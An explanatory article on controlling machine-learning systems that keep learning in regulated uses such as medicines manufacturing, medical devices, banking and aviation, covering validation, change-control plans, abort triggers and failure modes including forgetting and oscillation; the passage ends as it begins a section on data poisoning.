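# Controlling AI systems that keep learning in regulated use: limits on adaptation, conditions for stopping it, tests and human oversight

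## What it means for a validated system to keep learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters, or weights, come from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In most regulated uses, the parameters are fixed before the model is deployed, but some systems keep adjusting them in use, based on the data they process. This is called continual or adaptive learning. It fits badly with how regulated industries such as medicines, medical devices, banking and aviation accept new systems, because they accept one version based on its test results and learning then replaces that version with another.

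Pharmaceutical manufacturing is a good place to study the difficulty, because its rules on evidence and change are strict and fairly explicit.

### Validation and change control

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of quality rules for making medicines. The rules are needed because patients cannot see or smell whether a tablet is sound, and manufacturers cannot test every tablet, since testing destroys it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, or one in 20,000. Confidence in the rest has to come from the process that made them: the equipment, staff and procedures.

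Validation means demonstrating, with documented evidence, that a process or computer system is fit for its intended use. A system is in a validated state as long as that evidence still applies to it. Annex 15 of the European Commission's GMP guide requires validation over the whole life of a product and process. It also requires manufacturers to document any planned change that may affect quality and to assess its effect on the validated status, a duty known as change control. For software, the European rule is a single sentence in Annex 11, quoted in *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, which allows companies to change a system only in a controlled manner and under a defined procedure.

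One example of such evidence comes from a model that marks early tooth decay on dental X-rays, described in *Applying GAMP® Concepts to Machine Learning* (Staib, Williams and Wyn, 2023). In a clinical study, dentists who used it found 75.8% of early decay, compared with 44.3% for dentists who had only the X-ray. Those figures apply to the version tested in the study. If the model's weights change, the 75.8% is a reason to expect the new version to perform well, but not a measurement of its performance.

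(Data scientists use the word "validation" for something narrower. Their validation data serve to compare and tune models during development, and a separate test set judges the finished model. A data scientist may therefore call a model validated when a GMP inspector would say that nobody has tested it yet.)

### Static models and dynamic systems

A company can improve a model without letting it learn in use. Suppose the dental program reads one kind of image poorly. Under the procedure Staib and colleagues recommend, the developers collect more images of that kind, add some to the training set and keep the rest for testing. They run the old model on the enlarged test set, where its score may well fall because the test is harder. They then run the new model on the same set. If it reaches the required level, it goes live under the company's change procedure.

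A model under this regime is static, meaning that its parameters stay fixed in use and a new version enters only after human verification. A dynamic system updates its own model automatically while in use. The sequence of versions it passes through is called its adaptive learning path, and the original tests directly cover only the first version. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft rule on AI from an association of medicines inspectorates, would keep dynamic models out of critical uses. For static models, it calls for companies to detect any unauthorised change to a tested model. A dynamic system's parameters change by design, so such a check would either raise an alarm at every update or need some way to tell learning from tampering.

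Models may need to keep learning because static ones become outdated. Müller, Keine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* that machines wear and raw materials vary with batch and supplier, so a model with a fixed cut-off date gradually represents the process less accurately. They argue that ruling out learning can therefore carry its own risk. That seems right, although manual retraining can also solve this problem where the process changes slowly enough for people to keep up. They also claim that continual learning lowers the risk of overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of one data set. This is less convincing, since they warn in the same article that a learning model may give too much importance to recent events.

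### Autonomy and adaptiveness

Autonomy and adaptiveness call for different controls, though discussions of "autonomous" AI often conflate them. Autonomy is the extent to which a system's outputs take effect without people checking them first, while adaptiveness is the extent to which the system updates its own model. Any combination of the two is possible.

The dental program is low on both autonomy and adaptiveness, because the dentist decides whether to follow its suggestions and the training code is not part of the product. Automated visual inspection of injectable medicines is high on autonomy only: the machine rejects cracked or contaminated containers by itself, but its model can be entirely static. Software that drafts reports on production faults and retrains on operators' corrections is high on adaptiveness only, since a person approves every draft. A system is high on both if it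 adjusts a chromatography step (a method of separating substances) using recent process data, writes the new settings straight to the equipment and updates its own model as it goes. Müller and colleagues list the last two tasks as candidates for dynamic designs, and they note that high autonomy is already in use while high adaptiveness remains uncommon.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, grades both autonomy and adaptiveness. The autonomy stages below follow *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026), and the adaptiveness stages come from *AI Maturity Model for GxP Application* (Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022). GxP refers to GMP and related rules for areas such as trials and laboratories.

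| Stage | Autonomy | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such stage) | Fixed algorithm without machine learning |
| 1 | The system runs beside the process and decides nothing | People retrain a locked model |
| 2 | A person decides on every output | The system signals a need; people retrain it |
| 3 | The system acts; a user can correct it | Retraining is automatic, with a manual verification step |
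| 4 | The system acts and calls a person when data leave the specified range | The system learns alone towards a measurable goal |
| 5 | The system acts, controls and corrects itself | The system learns alone and sets its own strategy |

In the older paper, Erdmann and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean what is now called adaptiveness, and "control design" to mean what is now called autonomy.

Systems at the third stage of adaptiveness can be static or dynamic, and the 2022 text is unclear about where the line falls. One passage describes the manual step as approving the training data, while a worked example describes it as verifying the new version before anyone activates it. Only verifying the new version keeps the system static, because a person who has approved a data set has not seen how the model behaves after training on it.

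### Four ways of triggering an update

Müller and colleagues distinguish four designs for a dynamic system by what triggers an update. They describe a specific difficulty only for the design that updates with every data point, but the other three have difficulties too.

Retraining at fixed intervals is the easiest to plan around, because staff know when the next version is due and can be there to examine it. But the schedule doesn't depend on the data. A month of low production may yield too few examples to learn from, and if a new material arrives the day after an update, the model isn't trained on it until the next update.

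Retraining after a set number of data points guarantees a certain amount of data for each update. But the timing then depends on production volume, and on a busy line new versions may arrive faster than anyone can review them. A set number also doesn't guarantee variety. A model learns much less from ten thousand readings of one batch of plastic than from ten thousand readings across twenty batches.

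The design that retrains only when performance indicators cross a threshold depends on how reliably those indicators show a need for retraining. Measuring performance usually requires the correct answers for recent outputs, which may arrive late or only for some cases. A falling score can also have different causes. If a sensor is failing, the right response is to replace it. Automatic retraining will instead fit the model to the bad readings and may raise the score while the fault remains.

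Systems that update with each data point are the hardest to control, because there is hardly a "version" left to test. A system that updates on one reading per second would go through 86,400 versions in a day. Müller and colleagues want every dynamic system to record which model version was active and which decisions it prompted, but they concede that the architecture may make full tracing impossible in this case. They recommend interim versions, in effect snapshots taken at intervals, and numerical limits on the outputs. For an investigation, a company might partly rebuild an old model or show that surrogate versions behaved acceptably. Surrogate versions provide weak evidence, because good behaviour in a neighbouring version only makes it more likely that the version in use also behaved well.

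All four designs require a system that can retrain without outside information. They do not work if a laboratory has to supply the right answers by hand.

### What counts as learning

Changed weights are the plain case, but a system's behaviour can shift while every weight stays where it was.

Many models produce a score, and the surrounding software acts when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold for rejecting a container rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the line rejects fewer containers. An engineer would make this change under change control, but software that recalibrates the threshold from last week's production has the same effect on the product without anyone approving it. The draft Annex 22 is ambiguous about whether this recalibration counts as learning. Its scope clause describes static models as ones that do not "adapt their performance during use by incorporating new data", which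 would make the self-adjusting system dynamic. Its glossary refers only to whether the model's parameters are final, and on that reading a threshold outside the model does not matter.

Settings for a particular site or patient raise a similar question. If a device uses a formula to set itself by body weight, and the company tested that formula over the whole range of weights, the device isn't learning when it treats a heavier patient differently. But if it estimates the setting from each patient's responses and keeps revising it, it is learning, and the one approved release becomes a different version for each patient.

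A model's setting can also change while the model stays the same. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client's tool for grading the seriousness of production faults had learned from data at a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it graded every fault medium or low, including some that deserved a high grade. Each result looked plausible and staff approved it, so the error became apparent only when someone compared several months of results. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at any site whose data it has not learned from. Although the tool did not learn while in use, the case shows that evidence that a model works applies to a particular version in a particular setting, and may no longer hold if a company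 changes either.

Language-model agents are the newest case and probably the most awkward. A language model generates text from the text it receives. An agent, as Stockton and colleagues describe it, gives such a model a role, permitted activities and tools. A related technique, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches passages from a knowledge base and gives them to the model along with the question. This arrangement is static enough if staff maintain the knowledge base under change control. But if the agent itself saves users' corrections and notes on past cases there and consults them later, the same question can get one answer in March and another in June. This can happen without any change to the model's weights, because the model receives different text with the question.

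By the glossary of the draft annex this agent's model is static. ISPE's own definition of adaptiveness points the other way, since it speaks of the AI subsystem's "ability to automatically perform updates and thereby automatically self-improve", and the memory is part of the subsystem. The wider reading is the better one for anybody who has to control the system, because the company validated the behaviour of the whole and not a file of weights. It follows that the memory needs what a set of weights needs: dated copies, comparison between copies, a way back to an earlier one. In one respect it is easier to manage, since a person can read a stored note and delete it, while the influence of a single training example on the weights is very hard to take out again. (In GMP the question arises for now mainly in non-critical work, since the draft would bar language models from critical uses altogether.)

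A rough test for all these cases is whether the system will treat the same input next month as it does today if nobody approves a change. For models whose outputs vary randomly from run to run, the comparison has to use summary measures over many inputs.

### The four-part control strategy

ISPE's answer took several years to develop. Huysentruyt and colleagues, writing about systems that monitor the safety of medicines, had already distinguished rule-based static, AI-based static and AI-based dynamic systems, and had found validation frameworks only for the rule-based kind. Erdmann and colleagues' maturity model (printed in 2022, though Müller and colleagues date it to 2021) sorted systems into six levels with increasing demands. At the fifth level, for example, a company must periodically retest the system on a defined data set and check samples of its outcomes. For the sixth, autonomous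 learning, the table lists only "Validation concept currently under development".

ISPE added the term "dynamic systems" to GAMP 5, its general guide to computerised systems, in the second edition of 2022. *Use of a Control Framework to Limit Risk of AI in GxP* (Stockton, 2024) presents a risk framework that combines a system's maturity with its closeness to and influence on the patient, and uses the result to help set how often people review the system. In *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2025) recall that by the summer of 2023 many practitioners were asking whether AI could be validated at all. They give these questions as the reason for writing the *ISPE GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, which extends the treatment of dynamic systems in GAMP 5.

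Müller and colleagues summarise the guide as calling for a control strategy that covers both the model and its adaptive learning path, with four elements: robust data management, specific tests of the adaptive behaviour, well-designed human oversight, and clear abort triggers. The guide is advice from an industry body and has no legal force. The article is not an independent assessment of the guide, since Martin Heitmann contributed to both, and it offers no evidence that the four elements together are enough.

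Three of the elements are familiar from static models, but learning changes what each has to do. Production data become training data, so a faulty reading can affect later outputs as well as the current one. Tests have to cover the update procedure as well as the model, by checking what versions the procedure produces from a given stream of data. Overseers have to judge results and also distinguish ordinary learning from a suspicious trend. Müller and colleagues suggest giving them methods that show which inputs have gained or lost influence from one version to the next.

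The abort trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts adaptation when the system meets it. A static model has no such trigger because it does not learn. Halting adaptation does not undo earlier changes, so the version in use may still contain whatever set off the trigger. Müller and colleagues therefore pair the stop with a switch to a stable model without dynamic elements, or to fixed rules that take over the task.

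## Deciding whether the rules allow learning in use

A company that wants a system to learn in use should check whether the rules allow it before designing any controls. The answer depends on four facts, and it helps to establish them in this order: which sector's rules apply, how critical the use is, whether updates go live without a person verifying them, and whether an advance authorisation covers those updates.

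A camera system that inspects filled vials in a European plant and retrains itself every night falls under medicines rules. Its use is critical because it decides which vials reach patients, and no authorisation exists that could cover its automatic updates. Under the draft European rule, the company would have to stop the nightly learning and release new versions by hand. Heart-monitoring software that retrains every night and is sold in the United States as a medical device has a no less critical use, but US device law offers an authorisation for planned changes. A maker that holds one can let the software keep learning.

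| Sector | Automatic learning in critical uses | What must come first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines manufacturing | Not acceptable | No route; people verify each new version | Draft |
| US medicines manufacturing | No specific rule | Validation and change control under general GMP | In force |
| US medical devices | Possible | FDA authorisation of a plan for the changes | Law since 2022, plus guidance |
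| High-risk AI in the EU | Possible | A record of the planned changes in the first conformity assessment | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK banking | Possible | The bank's own validation and monitoring | Supervisory statement of 2023 |
| EU aviation | Outside the guidance | No route in the guidance | Concept paper of 2024 |

### Medicines manufacturing

The European Commission and PIC/S published draft Annex 22 for comment in July 2025. It covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models that "continuously and automatically learn and adapt performance during use" fall outside its scope and "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

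The draft has no specific rule on dynamic models for non-critical uses. If a model keeps learning while it forecasts demand for warehouse space, for example, the general rules for computerised systems apply, including the change control requirement in Annex 11. An automatic update can meet that requirement only if the company has approved the whole update procedure beforehand, including the checks the software runs and the point at which a person steps in.

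On a literal reading, the ban may not cover a model that retrains itself on the first of every month. Such a model is not static in the draft's sense, because it adapts by incorporating new data, but it doesn't learn "continuously" either. Of the four update designs that Müller and colleagues distinguish, only the one that updates with every data point is continuous beyond doubt. A company would still be unwise to rely on that reading, because the annex supports only static models and an inspector would probably interpret the ban according to its purpose. Adding human review does not help either, because the draft's clauses on it belong to a document about static models and create no exception for dynamic ones.

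The draft requires companies to put the tested model, the system around it and the process it serves under change control. After any change, they must evaluate whether the model needs retesting and fully justify any decision not to retest. A company can therefore still retrain a static model as often as it likes, provided that people verify each version before it enters use. In practice, how often it can retrain depends on how fast staff can assemble independent test data, run the test and sign off the result.

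Regulators may revise or drop the ban. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from an industry conference in April that regulators had finished reviewing the comments on the annex. Many respondents objected to outright bans on particular technologies and preferred rules based on how critical the use is and what controls are in place. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group is involved in the drafting, scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

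In the workshop notice, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts what the "validation paradigm for adaptive models" should be, how guardrails can remain effective while the underlying model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight is enough. The first question suggests that the drafters had no settled method for validating adaptive models. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) set aside an hour for regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models. Speakers from industry associations were to lead all six topics, including Martin Heitmann of ISPE on validation, so the open day was likely to produce a case for relaxing the ban. The drafting group reserved the second day for reviewing the contributions in private.

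However, the final annex could allow frozen language models under guardrails and still bar models that update themselves. Much of the pressure to relax the draft comes from companies that want to use generative AI and large language models, which the draft excludes because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model with frozen weights and no memory does not learn in use, but EMA's notice groups generative AI and language models with models that do.

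EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the publication date for the annex. A Pharmaceutical Online newsletter of 17 November 2026 still called it a draft. The annex is not binding until it is published, but a plant being designed now will probably operate under the final text. The company can protect itself by building the system so that staff can switch off the learning and keep running the model.

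In the United States, medicines manufacturers face no equivalent ban. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) notes that existing regulations do not specifically address AI and argues that "regulatory silence is not a prohibition". That is correct, but it doesn't mean that any particular system is approved. A manufacturer still has to persuade an inspector that its process is validated, and if it supplies both markets from one production line, it will in practice have to follow the stricter rule.

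### Medical devices in the United States

A US device maker normally has to make a new submission to FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA reviews and authorises together with the device. FDA may attach conditions, such as performance requirements for the changes or a duty to notify if the device does not function as intended. FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the section applies to all kinds of devices and that a plan is optional.

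For AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details as non-binding advice. FDA issued another final version in August 2025. The official summary of that version lists the same three parts of a plan, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the document also explains when a change still requires a new submission. A maker writing a plan today should work from the 2025 text.

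The **description of modifications** lists the changes the maker intends to make. In the 2024 text, FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. These can include retraining on new data from the same population and type of signal, supporting another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients for whom FDA has already authorised it, but not a new intended use. The description should also specify how often the maker will update the device.

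The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, including how the maker will inform users. The plan includes the acceptance criteria, so the maker cannot set them after seeing a new version's score.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks. Assessing the changes together matters for a system that learns, because several updates that each look harmless can add up to a device very different from the one FDA reviewed.

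Suppose the heart monitor raises too many false alarms in patients with pacemakers. The description could name retraining to reduce those alarms. The protocol could require that each new version still detect at least 95% of dangerous rhythms in recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data. The impact assessment would set the benefit, fewer alarms that nurses learn to ignore, against the risk of missing a real emergency. (The 95% is an invented figure. FDA gives no general threshold.)

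A plan must also make clear how each change takes effect. FDA calls a change automatic if software implements it, and manual if any step needs human input, review or a decision. The agency says it "will consider" plans with automatic changes. It notes their additional complexity, suggests that makers define boundaries or guardrails for the range of updates, and recommends that they discuss automatic changes with the agency before applying. A maker can therefore ask FDA to allow learned updates to take effect without human release, but FDA may refuse.

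Changes can also be global or local. A global change is the same on every device on the market. A local change varies with the hospital or patient, and the plan has to describe the conditions that justify the variation. Automatic local changes are the hardest to control because each device may become a different version, and testing one version provides only a little evidence about the others. With an automatic global change, the maker has only one new version to test and, if it goes wrong, withdraw.

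Section 515C also keeps the standard for comparing devices from drifting. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed. If that older product has a PCCP, the maker must compare the new product with the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each new product could be compared with the latest self-updated version of its predecessor, and the standard would gradually change. A modified version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

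If the plan's description does not include a change, the maker assesses it as if no plan existed. A minor change may need only internal documentation, while a significant one needs a new submission. If the description includes the change but the maker has not followed the protocol, the maker will probably need a new submission, since a plan is meant for changes that would otherwise have required one. Rewriting the plan generally requires a submission too. Departing from the plan without authorisation would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

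FDA does not treat it as a deviation when a maker chooses not to implement a planned change. Withholding an automatic update that fails its test should therefore cause no legal difficulty, but installing it takes the device outside the plan. For legal as well as technical reasons, the release check has to be able to block an update without human supervision.

The agency is still working out how to treat newer designs, and on 18 August 2026 FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is a basis for discussion without regulatory force, and it mentions that such devices could adjust continuously after deployment. It suggests a risk framework with two axes, clinical significance and autonomy, but none for adaptiveness,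 which needs its own controls.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which must pass a conformity assessment before they enter the market or go into use. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

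The exception refers to performance, so a provider that writes only "the model will retrain monthly" has specified an activity in advance but not its result. To rely on the exception with any confidence, the provider needs to state the range within which performance may change, which is much the same work as writing acceptance criteria for a PCCP.

The main difference is who examines the plan. FDA reviews a PCCP before the maker can use it. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and education, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. With these systems, the learning may well begin before any outsider has seen the planned range.

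Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must address any remaining loops with suitable measures. A vial-inspection model would have such a loop if staff re-examined only the vials it rejected, because it would never receive corrections for defects it missed.

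These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament and Council agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone them from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components under the product laws in Annex I, which include the medical-device regulations. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For medical devices, the deal also provided for a mechanism to limit AI Act requirements where device law already has similar ones.

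Neither annex covers medicines manufacturing itself, so a model in a medicines plant will rarely be high-risk under the Act unless it is a safety component of a listed product. Although the Act allows planned learning, a GMP rule that forbids it still applies.

### Banking and aviation

Bank supervisors leave most of the decision about learning in use to the bank. In its supervisory statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority treats dynamic recalibration, in which a model re-estimates its own parameters, as a model risk for the bank to manage. The bank monitors the effects and decides when the changes require revalidation. US supervisors took a similar approach in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which called for independent validation, continuing monitoring and revalidation after material changes but had no separate rule for models that update themselves.

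Aviation is closer to medicines manufacturing. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that finish learning before approval and excludes online learning, meaning learning during operation. This does not ban online learning, but an applicant would have no agreed method for showing that such a system is safe. Banking and aviation guidance is revised often, so a designer should confirm which text is in force before relying on any of these documents.

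One plausible reason for the contrast is that many bank errors are reversible. A lender can recalculate loans that a faulty version mispriced, but nobody can undo an injection or a plane crash.

### The argument over excluding dynamic models

The argument for excluding learning in use starts from the fact that validation evidence covers only one version. That fact alone shows that later versions need evidence too, but not that people must produce it. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, which presupposes that software can sometimes run an adequate test.

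A better argument for exclusion is that the harm can be hard to see. Suppose a model inspects 100,000 vials a day, of which 100 are defective, and catches 99 of the defective ones. An overnight update then lowers the catch to 97, so three defective vials get through each day instead of one. If staff re-inspect 10,000 accepted vials a day, they would find an average of 0.1 defective vials a day before the update and 0.3 after it. On most days they would find none in either case, and the plant could run the worse version for weeks before anyone noticed. A test on 1,000 vials with known defects would reveal the difference at once, with about 10 misses for the old version and 30 for the new one. This is a strong reason to test every version before release, but that is a weaker requirement than a ban.

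A ban is also easy to enforce. An inspector can check that a model has not changed by comparing the installed file with the approved one. Judging whether a learning system has stayed within acceptable limits is harder, because the inspector must understand the update procedure, the tests and the data used in both. This is a real advantage of a ban, but it makes supervision easier rather than the product safer.

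The standard reply is Müller and colleagues' point that frozen models become wrong too. An unchanged file proves that the software is the same, but not that it still works. The vial example supports this point equally well. If a new supplier's glass reflects light differently and the frozen model's catch falls from 99 to 97, re-inspection is just as unlikely to reveal the decline. The 1,000 test vials will not reveal it at all, because none of them is made of the new glass.

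Draft Annex 22 partly addresses this objection. It requires companies to assess any change in the physical objects that a model inspects, so a change of glass should prompt a decision about retesting. It also calls for regular performance monitoring and metrics that detect drift in the input data. These measures can reveal that a frozen model is out of date. The remaining dispute is whether people can then repair it in time.

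If, for example, a model starts two percentage points above its minimum performance and loses a tenth of a point each week, staff have 20 weeks to release a new version, which should be enough. If it loses a full point each day, they have two days, and manual release will probably be too slow. But a medicines process that shifts this quickly may well be out of control, in which case the company should stop the line and investigate instead of teaching the model to accept the new conditions. Learning in use is needed only where the process changes faster than people can release versions but stays within its validated limits. Much of the case against the ban depends on how many medicines processes meet that description, which is an empirical question.

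Fast change is not enough either, because retraining can correct a model's errors only if the new data include the correct answers. On the inspection line, nobody knows which defective vials got through, so nightly retraining would not correct the model's most dangerous error. A chromatography step is a more promising candidate if the plant can measure the purity of each run soon afterwards.

Excluding adaptive models from critical uses is therefore a sound default while regulators lack an agreed way to validate them. Exclusion is harder to defend as a permanent rule, because it treats a model that may adjust one setting within a narrow range the same as one that may change its whole strategy. The draft annex also applies only to models that acquired their function through training, so it does not cover a self-adjusting controller with hand-written rules, even if that controller has the same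 effect on the product. If regulators required prior authorisation modelled on a PCCP, they could allow the narrow adaptation and refuse the broad one, but they would need staff with the time and knowledge to review the plans.

In the meantime, a company can run a learning model alongside the frozen one and compare their performance on the same material. This should be compatible with the draft, because the learning model has no influence on the product. If the frozen model keeps up, the company has little reason to seek an exception; otherwise, it can use the figures to argue for one.

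## Listing the ways learning in use can fail

A control on a learning system works only against particular failures. A numerical limit on outputs does not help a group of patients whose cases the model has begun to miss, and a test on old data cannot reveal wrong labels in the new data. A company therefore needs a list of possible failures before it chooses its limits, tests and stopping conditions.

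A company can draw up the list by following a record through the update loop. The system collects data, attaches labels (the correct answers it learns from), adjusts the model, releases the new version and acts on its outputs, which affect the data it collects next. At each step, the company asks what could go wrong even if the software runs as designed. For each failure, it writes down the mechanism, how it would show up in the data and why a test of one frozen version would miss it.

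Müller and colleagues name some of these failures: reacting to random noise, oscillating, overemphasising recent events, and shifting gradually through many updates that each look acceptable. A complete list would also include forgetting rare cases, performing worse for some subgroups, learning from deliberately poisoned data, and learning from labels that the model's own outputs have distorted.

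### Fitting noise and oscillating between versions

All measurements contain chance variation, and a model that retrains on a small set of them will partly fit that variation. Suppose a process is steady, and a model estimates its average temperature from readings with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. An estimate from 20 readings has a standard error of 2/√20, or about 0.45 degrees, so two successive versions, each trained on its own 20 readings, will typically differ by about 0.6 degrees even though the process hasn't changed. With 2,000 readings per version, the typical difference falls to about 0.06 degrees.

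The problem gets worse if the model also acts on the process. If the output scatters randomly around its target and the system corrects each deviation in full before the line makes the next unit, that unit's deviation from target is its own random deviation minus the previous unit's. The two random deviations are independent, so their variances add, and the output has twice the variance it would have if the system left the settings alone.

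Overcorrecting a real deviation causes oscillation. If each correction is 1.5 times the deviation, a process that starts 1 unit too high ends up 0.5 too low, then 0.25 too high, and eventually settles. If each correction is more than twice the deviation, every swing is larger than the last.

Oscillation appears when successive versions of a model give alternating answers to the same stored inputs. Testing a single version misses this because each version may be acceptable on its own. Müller and colleagues try to prevent it by deploying an updated model only if the process is within specification and the model's quality score has improved. This helps less if the score comes from a small sample, because some new versions will then score better by luck.

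### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, oscillation in an adaptive controller destroyed an X-15, a rocket-powered research plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew. The controller adjusted its own gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move in response to an error in the plane's motion. High gain is useful in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but can make the plane unstable in denser air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the system just began to oscillate, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

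This method worked only while the controller could detect the oscillation. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation. The controller then raised the gain past the stable value, and the plane was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the fatal flight, which began to go wrong for a different reason. A minute after launch, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The plane later went into a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the controller began an oscillation that drove the control surfaces to their limits at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up within another 17 seconds, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

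NASA's accounts describe the controller as one of several causes. NASA (2015) says in a feature that it "contributed" and identifies the electrical fault as the initiating event. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident and that the oscillation induced by the controller produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the controller when he switched to manual control. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances with a simulated aircraft and a detailed model of the controller.

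The comparison with machine learning is limited because this controller adjusted its gain by a fixed rule and had no training data. But both kinds of system use an indirect signal to decide how to change, and can change in the wrong direction if something hides or distorts that signal. A test at one fixed gain would have missed the failure, since a gain that is too high for one part of a flight can be right for another. Routine use also gave little warning because, according to the 1971 report, the gain was away from its ideal value most of the time, usually with no effect that pilots could perceive.

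### Overweighting recent data

Many update procedures give extra weight to new data so that the model can keep up with a changing process. Suppose each nightly update gives the latest day 10% of the total weight and multiplies the weight of all older data by 0.9. After 30 nights, the data from before that period carry 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the total weight. After a week of unusual material from one supplier, that week's data carry 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The model may then perform well on this material but badly on the usual kind, and it will need time to recover when the usual kind returns.

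A model that keeps learning can get worse on data from other months and suppliers while its score on current data goes up, so ordinary monitoring can miss the loss. Staff can detect it only by running the new version on stored data from those months and suppliers. The original validation cannot reveal it if the first version gave equal weight to all the historical data.

### Forgetting rare cases

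Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model trains on new data and loses something it learned earlier. A neural network uses the same weights for many kinds of cases. Ordinary training adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the current batch and does nothing to protect performance on cases missing from it.

Suppose a vial-inspection model has learned to recognise a type of crack that affects one vial in 100,000, and it retrains every night on 20,000 vials. A batch will contain 0.2 of these cracks on average, and about 82% of batches will contain none. After enough updates without this crack, the weights that detected it may come to serve a more common purpose. Even if the model then misses every such crack, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.001 percentage points.

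If a system forgets how to detect rare cracks in vials, the live data won't show it until a cracked vial arrives, and perhaps not even then, because a crack that nobody notices doesn't get labelled. The first version's test on rare cracks was sound, so its good result stays on file even after the system has lost the ability. To measure forgetting, a company needs stored examples of the old cases, which it should collect before the learning starts.

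The company can correct overweighting of recent data by weighting the data differently. This won't correct forgetting if the training data no longer include the type of crack that the system has forgotten.

### Average gains that hide a loss in one subgroup

An update can improve a model's average performance while making it worse for some patients or products. Suppose a heart monitor serves 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have pacemakers, and it makes errors for 5% of each group. After an update, errors among patients without pacemakers fall from 450 to 360, while errors among those with pacemakers rise from 50 to 100. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 4.6%, although the rate for pacemaker patients doubles.

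*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) criticises judging updates by aggregate performance alone. An update meant to improve a model, it points out, can introduce new errors that significantly affect the model's users and any software that relies on it. The paper is about compatibility between versions rather than groups of patients, but the average hides the new errors in the same way.

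Users' habits can make the loss more serious. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, describes research in which updating a model to improve accuracy at the expense of compatibility could make people and AI perform worse together. A nurse who has learned to rely on the monitor for pacemaker patients will probably keep relying on it after the update.

The most direct evidence is a list, sorted by group, of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. This works only if the records identify the groups. Even if a careful validation tested every subgroup, it covers only the first version, and the balance between groups can shift with each new batch.

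### Deliberate poisoning of the data stream

An attacker who can influence a learning system's data can change the model without altering its software, and so distort its outputs even for data that nobody has tampered with. The attacker might be an outsider who has gained control of a sensor, or an employee who marks genuine alarms as false because they keep stopping the production line.

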